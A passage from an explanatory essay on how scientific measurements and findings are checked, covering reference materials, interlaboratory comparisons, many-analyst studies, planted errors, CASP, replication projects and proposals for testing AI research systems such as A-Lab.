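Teams in 2020 could also tune their software to HG002, whose answers were now public, so the organizers scored them on his parents, whose new answers were still secret. For most entries using one common short-read technology, the error rate was about the same for the parents as for the son, with a median ratio of 1.06. The ratio was higher for the best-performing entries, all of which used machine learning. Olson and colleagues think some overfitting is likely, meaning that the software had learned peculiarities of the practice sample. But the sequencing data also differed between family members,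 which could explain part of the gap. The test may also have understated overfitting, because parents share many variants with their son.

Clinical schemes avoid most of this by sending new samples in each round. Genome in a Bottle can't easily do the same, because establishing the correct answers for another person's genome could take a year or more.

### When the known answers were wrong

The latest reference is a nearly complete sequence of both copies of every HG002 chromosome. Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues checked an early draft with several sequencing technologies and made 38,037 small corrections (*A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics*, 2026). They estimate that about one letter in 8 million is still wrong. They found no errors in 99.35 percent of the sequence and excluded the rest, most of it long arrays of repeated genes.

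In regions that both references covered reliably, the new sequence differed from the 92 percent version at 219 variants. Nearly all of these were errors in the older reference, so software that reported those places correctly would have lost points when scored against it.

The new reference also shows how much the older type of test could miss. Hansen and colleagues found 66,544 errors in an earlier reconstruction of HG002's genome. Fewer than half were in regions that could be checked with a list of variants, even an updated list drawn from the new sequence.

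Even this reference has what Hansen and colleagues call a bootstrapping problem. When a new technology first reads a difficult region, few other methods can check the result. The sample's DNA also differs slightly from that of the man it came from, because it comes from cultured immune cells that had already rearranged their antibody genes. The researchers had to check those genes by hand. NIST is using the new sequence to build its next lists of variants. According to DNAnexus' *Genome in a Bottle (GIAB)*, a draft called v5.0q has already replaced the 92 percent version for HG002.

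### Mixtures of RNA

A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. Each spot captures RNA from a particular gene, and a brighter spot means more RNA. In the early 2000s, researchers disagreed about whether different arrays gave the same results. *Reproducibility of microarray data* describes some comparisons that found similar results and others in which the lists of active genes barely overlapped. *Review of the literature examining the correlation among DNA microarray technologies* describes a comparison of ten laboratories using the same RNA, in which the choice of laboratory could affect the results more than the type of array.

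The FDA started the MicroArray Quality Control project in 2005. *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Toxicogenomics Integrated with Environmental Sciences* reports that more than 130 scientists from 51 organizations took part in the project's first phase. They tested seven types of array, most of them at three sites, with five repeats of each sample.

The correct results were partly known in advance because samples C and D were mixtures of A and B. Sample A was a standard mixture of human RNA, and sample B was RNA from human brain. *The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity* reports that C was 75 percent A and 25 percent B, and D was the reverse. If a gene reads 100 in A and 20 in B, it should read about 80 in C and 40 in D. An array that reads double the true value on every sample will still pass this check, so the project also measured 1,297 genes by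 other laboratory methods, as *Dynamic association rules for gene expression data analysis* reports.

*Genomic-Wide Analysis with Microarrays in Human Oncology* reports that the results were consistent between sites using the same array, and that different arrays agreed closely on which genes differed between samples. Some of the earlier disagreement may have come from how researchers chose which genes to list. If two laboratories list only genes whose activity at least doubles, and one measures a 1.9-fold increase for a gene while the other measures a 2.1-fold increase, only the second will list it, even though their measurements nearly agree.

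However, brain RNA differs greatly from a general RNA mixture, so this comparison was easier than the ones most studies need to make. A researcher comparing healthy and diseased samples of the same tissue usually looks for much smaller differences.

A second phase covered how doctors and regulators might use microarrays. A third, called SEQC, tested RNA sequencing, which was replacing them. *The FDA’s Experience with Emerging Genomics Technologies* reports that all three phases were complete by the end of 2014.

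### Wood of known age

Radiocarbon laboratories date once-living material by measuring how much of its carbon-14 has decayed. They can check their dates against old wood, because tree rings give its age in calendar years without any measurement of carbon.

In the fourth international comparison, 85 laboratories had returned results by December 2000. Marian Scott, a statistician who helped organize it, gives the completion rate as 75 percent, so about 28 others had presumably signed up but not finished. Three of the materials had known ages. The table uses figures from Scott's report to compare the expected radiocarbon age of each with the laboratories' consensus.

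| Expected age (radiocarbon years) | Consensus | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2,215 | 2,232 ± 5 | 17 |
| 4,471 | 4,485 ± 5 | 14 |
| 4,495 | 4,508 ± 3 | 13 |

The consensus was slightly too old each time, by more than its own uncertainty would easily explain. This error would not have shown up in a scheme that used the consensus as its assigned value. The laboratories may not be at fault, because the calibration curve used to convert a calendar age into an expected radiocarbon age also has errors. Researchers need the curve because the amount of carbon-14 in the air has varied over the centuries, and other radiocarbon laboratories made it by measuring tree rings. In any case, 17 years is less than the usual uncertainty of a single date.

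*From the Guest Editor* lists criticisms that these comparisons gave laboratories a lot of extra work in a short time and captured their performance at only one moment. The laboratories also knew which samples were tests, and readers of the results could not tell which laboratory was which. The organizers have continued the series, and *Preliminary Results from Glasgow International Radiocarbon Intercomparison* (2023) describes a round that included samples of known age, duplicates, and samples linked to earlier rounds.

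### Recent comparisons

Proteomics has improved since HUPO's test, though recent comparisons still rely heavily on central analysis. In 2024 Merrihew, Maurais and colleagues reported sending 16 laboratories in 10 countries material from seven human cell lines and two mixtures of those lines. Each laboratory prepared and measured the samples in its own way. After a common analysis, the results for each cell line grouped together regardless of which laboratory produced them, and the results for a mixture of four lines fell in the middle of those four, as expected.

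That is a good result, but the researchers had first used a statistical correction to remove differences between the datasets. The correction works well when every laboratory has measured the same samples. It is much riskier when one laboratory has measured mostly sick people and another mostly healthy ones, because it may also remove the effect of the disease.

Other comparisons tested less of the process. In a 2025 study, *Multicenter Longitudinal Quality Assessment of MS-Based Proteomics in Plasma and Serum*, eight German centers measured the same blood samples three times over 9 to 12 months. The proteins in the samples had already been cut into peptides, and one team analyzed all the data, so the study didn't test sample preparation or each center's own analysis.

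A materials study had less success. Magnetic hyperthermia damages tumors by heating magnetic nanoparticles with an alternating field. *Unravelling Challenges in Heating Power Measurements for Magnetic Hyperthermia* (2026) compares laboratories' measurements of this heating. Of the 21 laboratories in the first round, 12 took part in the second. For one sample, results had a standard deviation of about 30 percent in both rounds. For the other, it was 63 percent in the first round, or 23 percent without the two laboratories that had the most extreme results. The researchers could not identify what caused those extreme results.

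Most of the laboratories that took part twice were in similar positions both times. Random scatter would have changed their positions, so many of the differences between laboratories must come from lasting features of their equipment or procedures.

Self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots perform them, would be natural candidates for such tests, but there seems to be no published comparison of several of them measuring the same known samples. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) reviews how much they speed up research, not whether their measurements are right. A constant bias might do little harm in a search for the best material, since a machine that reads everything 10 percent too high will still rank the materials correctly. Slow drift would be worse, because if readings creep upward, materials tested later will look better, and the software will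 choose its next experiments based on those misleading readings.

### What a perfect score would leave open

These tests covered one stage of research, from a prepared sample to a measurement or a list of identified molecules. The truth challenges covered only the software part. None of the tests checked whether a laboratory had asked a sensible question, chosen the right people to study or drawn the right conclusion.

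In a well-known 2002 proteomics study, a prominent group reported that patterns of proteins in blood could detect ovarian cancer, even at an early stage, with nearly 100 percent accuracy. *Advances in Proteomic Technologies and Its Contribution to the Field of Cancer* recounts the excitement that followed and the later reports of flaws in the method. A study like this can fail even if every measurement is right. If the cancer patients' blood sat longer before it was frozen than the comparison group's, some proteins would break down, and a perfect instrument would correctly find a difference that had nothing to do with cancer. A laboratory that could identify all 20 of HUPO's proteins could still make this mistake.

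### Who paid, and why the tests stayed occasional

Public money paid for much of this work. Canada's national health research agency, Genome Quebec and McGill University funded the HUPO study. American federal agencies led the genome and microarray projects. The University of Glasgow funded the latest radiocarbon round, according to its *Glasgow International Radiocarbon Inter-comparison (GIRI)* (2023). In Australia, the clinical scheme organizer RCPAQAP has tried to make protein testing more regular. Its *The development of a mass spectrometry technical quality assurance program* (2019) describes a government-funded project to develop a program for laboratories that detect disease-related proteins.

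Clinical schemes have a steadier income than research schemes because the law requires laboratories to enroll, and many of those laboratories measure the same analytes every day for years. If a round of samples cost $500,000 to prepare, the 36,000 or so American laboratories that must enroll would each pay about $14, while 85 radiocarbon laboratories would each pay nearly $5,900. Research methods also change quickly, so a sample that took three years to develop may suit instruments that are no longer in use.

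Voluntary tests also have to be lenient with the people who take them. Olson and colleagues did not require teams in the truth challenge to submit reproducible methods, because doing so would have discouraged some from entering. Five of the 20 teams chose not to share their methods for publication, and the published analysis leaves out their results. *Measurements of heterogeneity in proteomics analysis of the nanoparticle protein corona* reports the results of sending identical samples to 17 American proteomics facilities, but identifies the facilities only by random numbers. Scientists therefore could not use the scores to choose where to send samples, and a facility that did badly had little reason to fear losing customers.

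## What can be checked when nobody knows the answer?

HUPO's organizers could grade laboratories because they had chosen the 20 proteins themselves. Nobody has such a list for a new finding, so scientists compare laboratories or analysts with one another, plant errors to see who notices them, wait for a later measurement, or repeat the study. These methods catch quite different errors.

### Agreement between laboratories

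Suppose 25 laboratories measure the same sample and their results scatter by 2 percent. If their errors are independent, the average is uncertain by only 2/√25, or 0.4 percent. If they also share a bias of 3 percent, perhaps because they all bought the same calibrator, the scatter and the apparent uncertainty stay the same, but the average is 3 percent from the true value. Adding 75 laboratories with the same calibrator would reduce the apparent uncertainty to 0.2 percent without reducing the bias. Peer group averages can hide a shared bias in the same way.

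Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because at least one of the results must be wrong. The best-known case is the gravitational constant, G, which sets how strongly any two masses attract each other. Physicists have been trying to measure G precisely for more than two centuries, which is difficult because gravity between objects small enough to fit in a laboratory is extremely weak.

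CODATA, the international committee that recommends values for physical constants, bases its value for the gravitational constant, G, on 16 measurements. We can divide each measurement's distance from the recommended value by its stated uncertainty. According to *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024), the three largest ratios were 7.7, 6.8 and 4.8. If the stated uncertainties were right, a ratio of 4.8 or more would occur by chance only about once in 600,000 measurements. The committee multiplied all 16 uncertainties by 3.9, which brought every ratio down to 2 or less.

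That correction makes the numbers consistent, but it doesn't identify the faulty experiments. Merkatas, Toman and colleagues object in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) that this kind of correction tends to penalize measurements close to the consensus too heavily. They call scatter that the stated errors don't explain "dark uncertainty", and say the same pattern often appears when laboratories in other fields compare results.

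Two of the three worst outliers came from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris, and their values almost coincide. Their agreement is weak evidence that they are right because, as *Bayesian analysis of systematic errors* (2022) points out, experiments that share a method or a team may underestimate their errors in similar ways.

### Repeating the French measurement

In 2016 BIPM shipped its balance to NIST in Maryland, where Stephan Schlamminger's team spent ten years on the experiment. Four heavy cylinders stand on a carousel around four lighter ones, which sit on a disk hanging from a metal strip about as thin as a hair. The heavy cylinders attract the lighter ones and twist the strip. The team measured the twist directly, then made a second measurement by applying just enough voltage to keep the disk still. They did both with copper masses and repeated them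 with sapphire.

Schlamminger worried that he might unconsciously steer the result toward the French one, so a colleague subtracted a secret number from the weights of some of the masses and sealed the number in an envelope. Schlamminger nearly opened the envelope in 2022 but realized he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He opened it at a conference in July 2024. The team then continued its analysis, which could no longer be blind, and published its result in April 2026.

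The new value is 6.67387 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, 0.0235 percent below the French one. Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down* notes that it is closer to the recommended value. The same balance gave clearly different results to different teams, which suggests that a permanent flaw in the hardware doesn't fully explain the difference. But the hardware had also changed slightly. Scientific American's *One scientist’s 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity* reports that the Americans replaced the hanging disk and rewrote the software.

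The American results don't agree very well among themselves either. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, examined the four separate values of G, in units of 10⁻¹¹:

| Masses | Twist measured directly | Disk held still by voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 6.674021 | 6.673642 |
| Sapphire | 6.673636 | 6.672637 |

The highest and lowest values differ by 0.021 percent, which is nearly as large as the gap between the American and French results. Kumar calculates that the four values scatter about 2.9 times as much as their stated errors allow. NIST called the copper and sapphire results virtually identical in its announcement, which seems to overstate the agreement for the pair measured with voltage.

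Kumar also found that the direct method gave a slightly larger twisting force than the voltage method in all four comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.1 trillionths of a newton-meter. A fixed percentage error in one method should have made the gap more than twice as large for copper as for sapphire, because the heavier copper produces more than twice the twisting force. The gap was about the same for both, so the cause may be a small constant twisting force added in one of the methods. Four comparisons are not many, and they don't show which method is at fault. Still, nobody needed to know G to notice the problem. Clinical laboratories use similar reasoning when they dilute a specimen to look for interference.

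### When people need a shared answer

For some purposes, agreement is useful even if the agreed value is slightly wrong. Since 2019 a fixed value of the Planck constant, a quantity from quantum physics, has defined the kilogram. Any institute with the right equipment can now establish its own kilogram, but the institutes' kilograms don't yet agree well enough for everyday use.

BIPM's *Mise en œuvre de la troisième valeur de consensus du kilogramme* (2025) describes the temporary solution. Ten institutes compared their results. Six used balances that weigh a mass against an electromagnetic force, one used a related balance, and three worked out the mass of a nearly perfect silicon sphere by adding up the masses of its atoms. A committee used this comparison and the two before it to set a consensus value, which has been in force since March 1, 2026. This value lowers masses traceable to the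 old definition by 12 micrograms, with an uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

Weighing against a magnet and counting atoms are unlikely to go wrong in the same way, so their average is more trustworthy than the average of 25 laboratories that share one calibrator. A kilogram in Canada based on that average will match one in Türkiye, even if the average is a few micrograms off.

### Agreement between analysts

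Researchers can also disagree about what a set of measurements means, and organizers give many teams the same data to see how much. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues did this in 2020 with brain scans of 108 people making risky decisions. According to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, they asked 70 teams nine yes-or-no questions, each about whether activity in a particular brain region was significantly related to some feature of the task. *The Failure of Blobology*, a critical commentary, reports that the share of teams answering yes ranged from about 6 percent for some questions to 84 percent for another.

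On average, about 20 percent of the teams disagreed with the majority. Nobody knows the right answers, but if each question has one, at least about a fifth of the teams' answers must be wrong, and more if the majority was ever wrong. The level of disagreement therefore gives a minimum for the error rate but no maximum, because all 70 teams could agree on an answer and be wrong.

*Same data, different analysts* (Gould, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) was a larger study in ecology, with more than 170 teams and two unpublished datasets. The first dataset came from an experiment in which researchers moved blue tit chicks between nests to make some broods larger and others smaller, and teams were asked how competition with siblings affected the chicks' growth. The second covered 351 plots in Australia, and teams were asked how grass affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The table shows how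 many teams reached each conclusion.

| Conclusion | Blue tits | Eucalyptus |
|---|---|---|
| Negative effect, stated firmly | 37 | 6 |
| Negative effect, with reservations | 27 | 12 |
| Mixed effects | 5 | 8 |
| No effect, or none found | 5 | 31 |
| Positive effect, with reservations | 0 | 4 |
| Positive effect, stated firmly | 0 | 2 |

Most of the blue tit teams agreed that siblings slow a chick's growth, though their estimates ranged almost continuously from a large effect to none. The eucalyptus results were much less consistent. Of 79 usable estimates, 53 were statistically indistinguishable from zero, 15 were significantly negative and 11 were significantly positive. Most published papers report only one analysis or a few, so readers have little idea what other analyses would have shown.

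Other ecologists rated each team's methods. Their ratings were not strongly related to how far a result was from the average, but they do seem to have identified the most extreme eucalyptus results. *Same data, different analysts* shows that dropping every eucalyptus analysis that any reviewer had called unpublishable reduced the variance beyond chance from 0.27 to 0.01. Dropping the four most extreme results had the same effect. Keeping only teams with a self-described proficient or expert statistician raised the variance to 0.58, so at least some of the extreme results came from teams that claimed statistical skill.

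Distance from the average is also a poor measure of error, because a team that corrects for a problem the others overlooked will look like an outlier, just as an accurate laboratory does in a biased peer group.

Some of the spread in such studies may come from teams correctly answering different questions, rather than from error. *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease* describes how sociologists re-examined an earlier project in which 29 teams studied whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The sociologists found four interpretations of the question among the teams.

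How much results vary also depends on whether one compares their statistical significance or their size. For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau and colleagues asked 73 teams whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17 percent were significantly positive, and the rest were not significant. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) pointed out in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* that 90 percent of the standardized estimates were between −0.037 and 0.037. Nearly all the teams had found an effect close to zero, though some of these tiny effects were statistically significant.

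The widest survey so far is part of SCORE, a program funded by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five people reanalyze the original data for each. Nearly the same numerical result as the original came out of 34 percent of the reanalyses, while 74 percent reached the same conclusion and 2 percent reached the opposite one. These results are more reassuring about the direction of published effects than about their size.

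Analysts may also agree more when they know what to expect. In a 2025 study of brain measurements made by shining infrared light through the skull, *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 groups tested seven hypotheses. The two hypotheses with the most support, from 81 and 58 percent of the groups, were already well established in the literature. Agreement alone can't show whether these effects were stronger or the analysts kept adjusting their methods until they saw what they had read about.

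### Planting errors in real work

Journals usually ask two or three experts to look for mistakes in a manuscript before they publish it. Nobody can say what share of the mistakes these reviewers find, because nobody has a full list of them. To measure this share, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, added known mistakes to manuscripts. Their trial involved 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and also tested whether training helped.

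Researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. The reviewers found on average between 2.58 and about 3 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30 percent, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

Adding reviewers raises the chance of catching an error, but only gradually. If each reviewer has an independent 30 percent chance of noticing a particular error, two reviewers will both miss it 49 percent of the time, and three will all miss it 34 percent of the time. An editor would need nine reviewers for a 95 percent chance that at least one notices it. The real figures are probably worse, since some errors are hard for any reviewer to notice.

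Some reviewers must also have been more skilled or more careful than others. In the paper with the lowest average, the number of errors each reviewer found had a standard deviation of 1.9. It would have been about 1.4 if they had all had the same 29 percent chance of spotting each error. Training doesn't seem to close the gap. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, concluded from ten studies that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

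Planted errors can also be used to estimate roughly how many real errors a paper contains. If a reviewer finds 30 percent of the planted errors and three that nobody planted, the paper probably had about ten real errors, about seven of which remain. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. They may well be harder, because the original researchers, who knew the work best, have already missed them. Planted errors also can't include kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought of yet.

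### Answers that arrive later

Predictions can be checked later if the answer is unknown now but will be found soon. Biologists have tested predictions of protein structure this way since 1994. A protein is a long chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years, while determining the order of the amino acids is easy.

Every two years, the organizers of a contest called CASP ask experimental laboratories for proteins whose structures they have just worked out, or soon will, but have not made public. The organizers send each protein's amino acid sequence to the contestants, who must submit predicted structures by a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

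Assessors lay the predicted shape over the experimental one and calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions (an ångström is about the width of a hydrogen atom). The main score is the average of these four percentages, so 70, 85, 95 and 100 percent give a score of 87.5. On the hardest proteins, the best median score rose from under 60 in 2018 to 87 in 2020, when DeepMind entered its AI system AlphaFold 2. AlphaFold 2's median across all the proteins was 92.4, and the organizers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

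This evidence convinced people quickly, in large part because of the contest's design. The answer isn't public, so contestants can't tune their software to it, as teams in the genome challenge could with HG002. They also can't quietly withdraw a bad prediction after seeing the result.

The contest still relies on experimental structures, which are themselves measurements with errors. It also covers only proteins whose shapes laboratories can determine, while people mostly want predictions for the others. Some of those can't be measured because they are floppy or unstable, which may also make them harder to predict. A high score is good evidence about a new protein only to the extent that the protein resembles those in the contest.

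Few research questions reliably get answers within months. Replications can supply some, since a forecaster can predict whether a finding will hold up before anyone repeats the study. SCORE, which involved 865 researchers, tested how well people and machines make such predictions (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026).

### Repeating a random sample

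New York's inspectors checked clinical laboratories by remeasuring a few of the specimens the laboratories had already reported on. The nearest equivalent in research is to pick published findings at random and repeat the studies. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) did this for SCORE in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, on a larger scale than most earlier projects. They repeated the studies behind 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals.

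A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. By this standard, 49.3 percent of the papers replicated, with a margin of error of about five points. In about 10 percent, the new result was significant but showed an opposing pattern. Among results that could be expressed as correlations, the median was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the new ones.

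Whether a result "held up" depends on the definition, though. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got success rates from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. The highest rate came from pooling the old and new data, which counts the original evidence again. Some of the lowest came from checking whether the original and new effects were about the same size, so a much larger new effect also counted as a failure.

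The sample was random at first but became less so. The researchers drew 3,900 papers at random and made 1,500 eligible for replication. They started 198 replications and finished 164. Which ones they started and finished depended on what they could afford and what somebody was willing to repeat. Psychology made up 24 percent of the papers at the start and 35 percent at the end. An inspector who remeasured only the easiest specimens to reach would have the same problem. Success rates didn't differ clearly between disciplines, so the change in the mix of disciplines probably had little effect, but cheap studies may be more or less reliable than expensive ones in the same discipline.

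A reader can infer little about any single paper from an overall rate of about half. The rate would be the same whether every paper had even odds or half were solid and half were hopeless. A reader who knows nothing else about a claim can start from even odds, but should move away from them after learning whether the study had 50 participants or 50,000.

Even trying to replicate the particular claim may not settle whether it is true. Suppose half of all claims are true, and a replication has 545 participants, the median sample size in SCORE. If a true effect is as large as 0.25, the replication will almost certainly find it, so a claim that fails is almost certainly false. But if true effects are nearer 0.10, the replication will find one only about 65 percent of the time, and a claim that fails still has about a 26 percent chance of being true.

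A successful replication is stronger evidence that the effect exists, but it doesn't show that the researchers have explained it correctly. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication may share a design flaw. Suppose coffee drinkers are more likely to smoke. A study that ignores smoking will find that people who drink more coffee get more lung cancer, and a careful replication that also ignores smoking will find the same thing. Social scientists rarely have anything like New York's reference method to expose such a flaw.

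### Which checks work for an unfamiliar finding?

All of these checks weaken as a finding becomes less like earlier ones, but some weaken much faster than others. The table lists them roughly in order, starting with those that depend least on resemblance to earlier findings. Prediction contests and replications appear twice because checking a claim directly is very different from judging it by how similar claims have done.

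| Check | What has to resemble earlier work | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating this study | Very little, if others can follow the procedure | The finding, but not its explanation |
| A later answer to this question | Only the way of measuring the answer | The finding |
| Reanalyzing the same data | The data must suit methods that analysts already know | The finding, but only the step from data to conclusion |
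| Agreement between laboratories | Several laboratories must already be able to measure the same quantity | The finding if their methods differ, otherwise only that they use the method consistently |
| A good record in prediction contests | The new question must resemble past ones | The method |
| A field's replication rate | The claim must resemble the ones in the sample | None of the three, only the field's average |
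| Finding planted errors | Real errors must resemble the planted ones | The investigator, here the reviewer |

The checks at the top are the most useful for a new finding, but they also take the most work. Repeating a study can take as much work as the original.

Only planted errors directly test a particular person, and the *BMJ* trial used them to test people who check research, not people who produce it. Replications could build up a record for each investigator, as proficiency testing does for each laboratory. But few researchers have had even three of their findings repeated, and a perfect record that short would be weak evidence of above-average reliability. If half of all claims hold up, an investigator of average reliability has a one in eight chance of passing all three replications.

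## How could AI systems that do research be tested in this way?

A scientist may wait years for other people to repeat three findings, but an AI system could work through hundreds of test cases in a day. It could build a much longer track record than almost any human researcher has. However, many developers don't currently publish enough for an outsider to repeat a single run.

### What developers disclose

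In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed systems that carry out at least one stage of research on their own, such as proposing an idea, running an experiment or writing a paper. They read the full papers on 24 working systems, most of which do research on AI itself, and recorded what each developer had made public.

The developers of 20 systems (83 percent) had released their code. Only nine (38 percent) had released the step-by-step records of a run, or the random seeds, numbers that fix the software's chance decisions so that someone else can repeat them. Nine reported a method for checking whether a result was new. A third did not say how they had selected the results they published, which matters because these systems can easily try many things. Among 20 worthless experiments, at least one will often look like a success by chance, just as a healthy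 person who has 20 blood tests will often get a result outside the normal range.

One person did most of the classifying. A second person also classified ten of the systems from their abstracts, and agreed with the first on 90 percent of the entries about released material but only 50 to 60 percent of those about autonomy, novelty checks and the selection of results. The figures for code and seeds are therefore more reliable than the others. Nobody tested whether the released code still runs.

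Nine of the systems use their results to decide what to do next. Ding and colleagues asked whether these systems rely on anything external, such as a physical measurement or an independent checker, to determine when a result should change the next hypothesis. Seven use an internal score instead. The developers of an eighth say it uses feedback, but the released material doesn't show this. Only CAMEO, a materials system from 2020 not built on a language model, had an outside check. Another system, ChatBattery, had its final candidate made in a real laboratory, but only after the search was over.

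An AI system's internal score, like a laboratory's own control chart, can look fine while every result is biased. The score may be even less reliable if the model grades itself. The paper on ChemCrow, a system that gives a language model chemistry tools, reports that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it judged its own work.

### A-Lab's new materials

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, does check its products with a physical measurement. Its robots mix and heat powders to make inorganic materials such as metal oxides, then fire X-rays at the product. Atoms in a crystal repeat at regular distances, so the X-rays scatter most strongly at particular angles, and the resulting pattern of peaks helps identify the material. Software compares this pattern with the one the target compound should produce. If the software classifies the attempt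 as a failure, it changes the recipe.

In November 2023 the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon objected on social media and then joined a fuller reanalysis. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that resulted, concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials.

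Leeman and colleagues' main objection was about how the atoms were arranged. A-Lab took its targets from a database of predicted crystals in which each element has its own positions. In many real materials, two metals share the same positions at random. Leeman and colleagues examined the 36 compounds that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, including two made with human help. For 24 of them, a disordered version was already known and nothing in the data showed that A-Lab had made the ordered one.

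One of these was an oxide with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. If the metals had been ordered, the pattern should have had an extra peak near 21 degrees, but it didn't. The crystal's repeating unit was 4.203 ångströms wide, about a quarter of the way from pure magnesium oxide (4.214) to pure nickel oxide (4.172), as expected for a random three-to-one mixture of the two. Chemists have studied such mixtures for years.

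X-rays can't always show whether a compound is ordered or disordered. Tin and antimony atoms have almost the same number of electrons, so they scatter X-rays almost equally. For one compound of lead, tin and antimony, the ordered and disordered versions would produce nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues thought A-Lab had probably made the disordered one.

They also found that in 18 of the 36 cases, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one very poorly. In eight, the team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted, and three compounds were already in the standard database of known crystals. Only one of the 36 had none of these faults. Susan Latturner, a chemist who was not involved, told Chemistry World (2024) that the AI had not accounted for the fact that one element can replace another in a solid without changing its structure, so it classified each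 new composition as a new compound.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied to Palgrave in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the results. He agreed that a person could analyze the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a fair description of the experiment, but finding out whether the 41 compounds are real requires the better analysis that a person could do.

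In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They reanalyzed the patterns for the other 40 by hand, confirming the platform's conclusion for 36 and finding four inconclusive. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the amended tally as 36 compounds from 57 targets, or 63 percent, down from 71 percent.

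The A-Lab team and its critics still disagree widely about how well the software identified the lab's products. The team had the original data, and outside reviewers assessed its new analysis, but it was checking its own claims. The critics had to reconstruct the data from published plots and did not consider their own fits definitive. The two sides may also disagree partly because they used different standards for a correct identification, since a pattern can be consistent with a compound without showing that its metals are ordered.

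The novelty claim no longer stands in either case. In *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) blame the errors on the decision to treat an automated process's output as a discovery without independent verification. They point out that none of the errors required a fault in the robots.

An outside organizer could have tested A-Lab's measurement step simply by sending it a few powders of known disordered oxides and asking what they were. If the software had reported new ordered compounds, the team would have known about the problem before it published. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a newer A-Lab platform for materials that react with air, in which the X-ray work is only semi-automated.

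### Three proposals

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) proposes checking an AI system's scientific judgment on known cases, much as chemists check a thermometer with pure standards. The examiner writes a correct laboratory report, then makes altered copies that each contain one intended error. The examiner first asks the AI to evaluate the report, as a routine request. Next, the examiner says that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, without saying what, and finally asks for a line-by-line check.

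Lavinda tried this in July 2026 on the free version of ChatGPT, using a student experiment that makes adipic acid from cyclohexene. The model caught three of the five planted errors at first and all five after the second message. The test also included a correct report to measure false alarms, because a model that flagged everything would also catch every error. The model calculated the correct report's yield correctly throughout, but in the final check it called the melting point "almost too good," which was no reason to doubt the result.

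The most interesting error was a change from 2.75 milliliters of cyclohexene to 2.75 liters. The model accepted the larger volume, treated the other ingredient as the one that ran out first, and reported a yield of 51.2 percent. It also described the product's purity favorably. When it later identified the wrong unit, it left the yield at 51.2 percent, although the correct figure was about 55.5. Tests therefore need to score finding an error separately from correcting it.

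The trial was very small, with one run of each case and one grader who knew the answers. Three detections out of five is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. The second message also hinted that something might be wrong, which a scientist unaware of a real error couldn't do.

Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, proposes something closer to re-performance. Barnes, an astronomer, ranks computer analyses done with AI on a six-level scale called the PROOF ladder:

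1. The code and data are consistent, and automatic tests cover nearly all of the code.
2. The researchers publish the data and explain how they used AI.
3. They publish instructions for reproducing the results, ideally down to the last byte, and have followed these themselves.
4. A public record covers every step from the raw data onward, including everything the researchers typed to the AI.
5. The researchers build a new analysis with a different AI agent and get results within limits they published beforehand.
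6. Independent researchers do the same with several agents and publicly confirm the results.

The limits at level 5 work like the allowed differences in proficiency testing, except that the researchers choose their own. Barnes also recommends planting errors in the code, for example by changing a "less than" sign to "greater than," to see whether the automatic tests detect them. Barnes says that reaching the top level doesn't show that a result is true. The observations may be corrupt, the researchers may have misunderstood the problem, or different agents may have introduced the same bug.

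Unlike proficiency testing, the ladder requires a lot of work for each result. Barnes expects people to use the top level mainly for dramatic claims, such as the discovery of life on another world. The software Barnes wrote to help researchers climb the ladder currently goes only to level 3.

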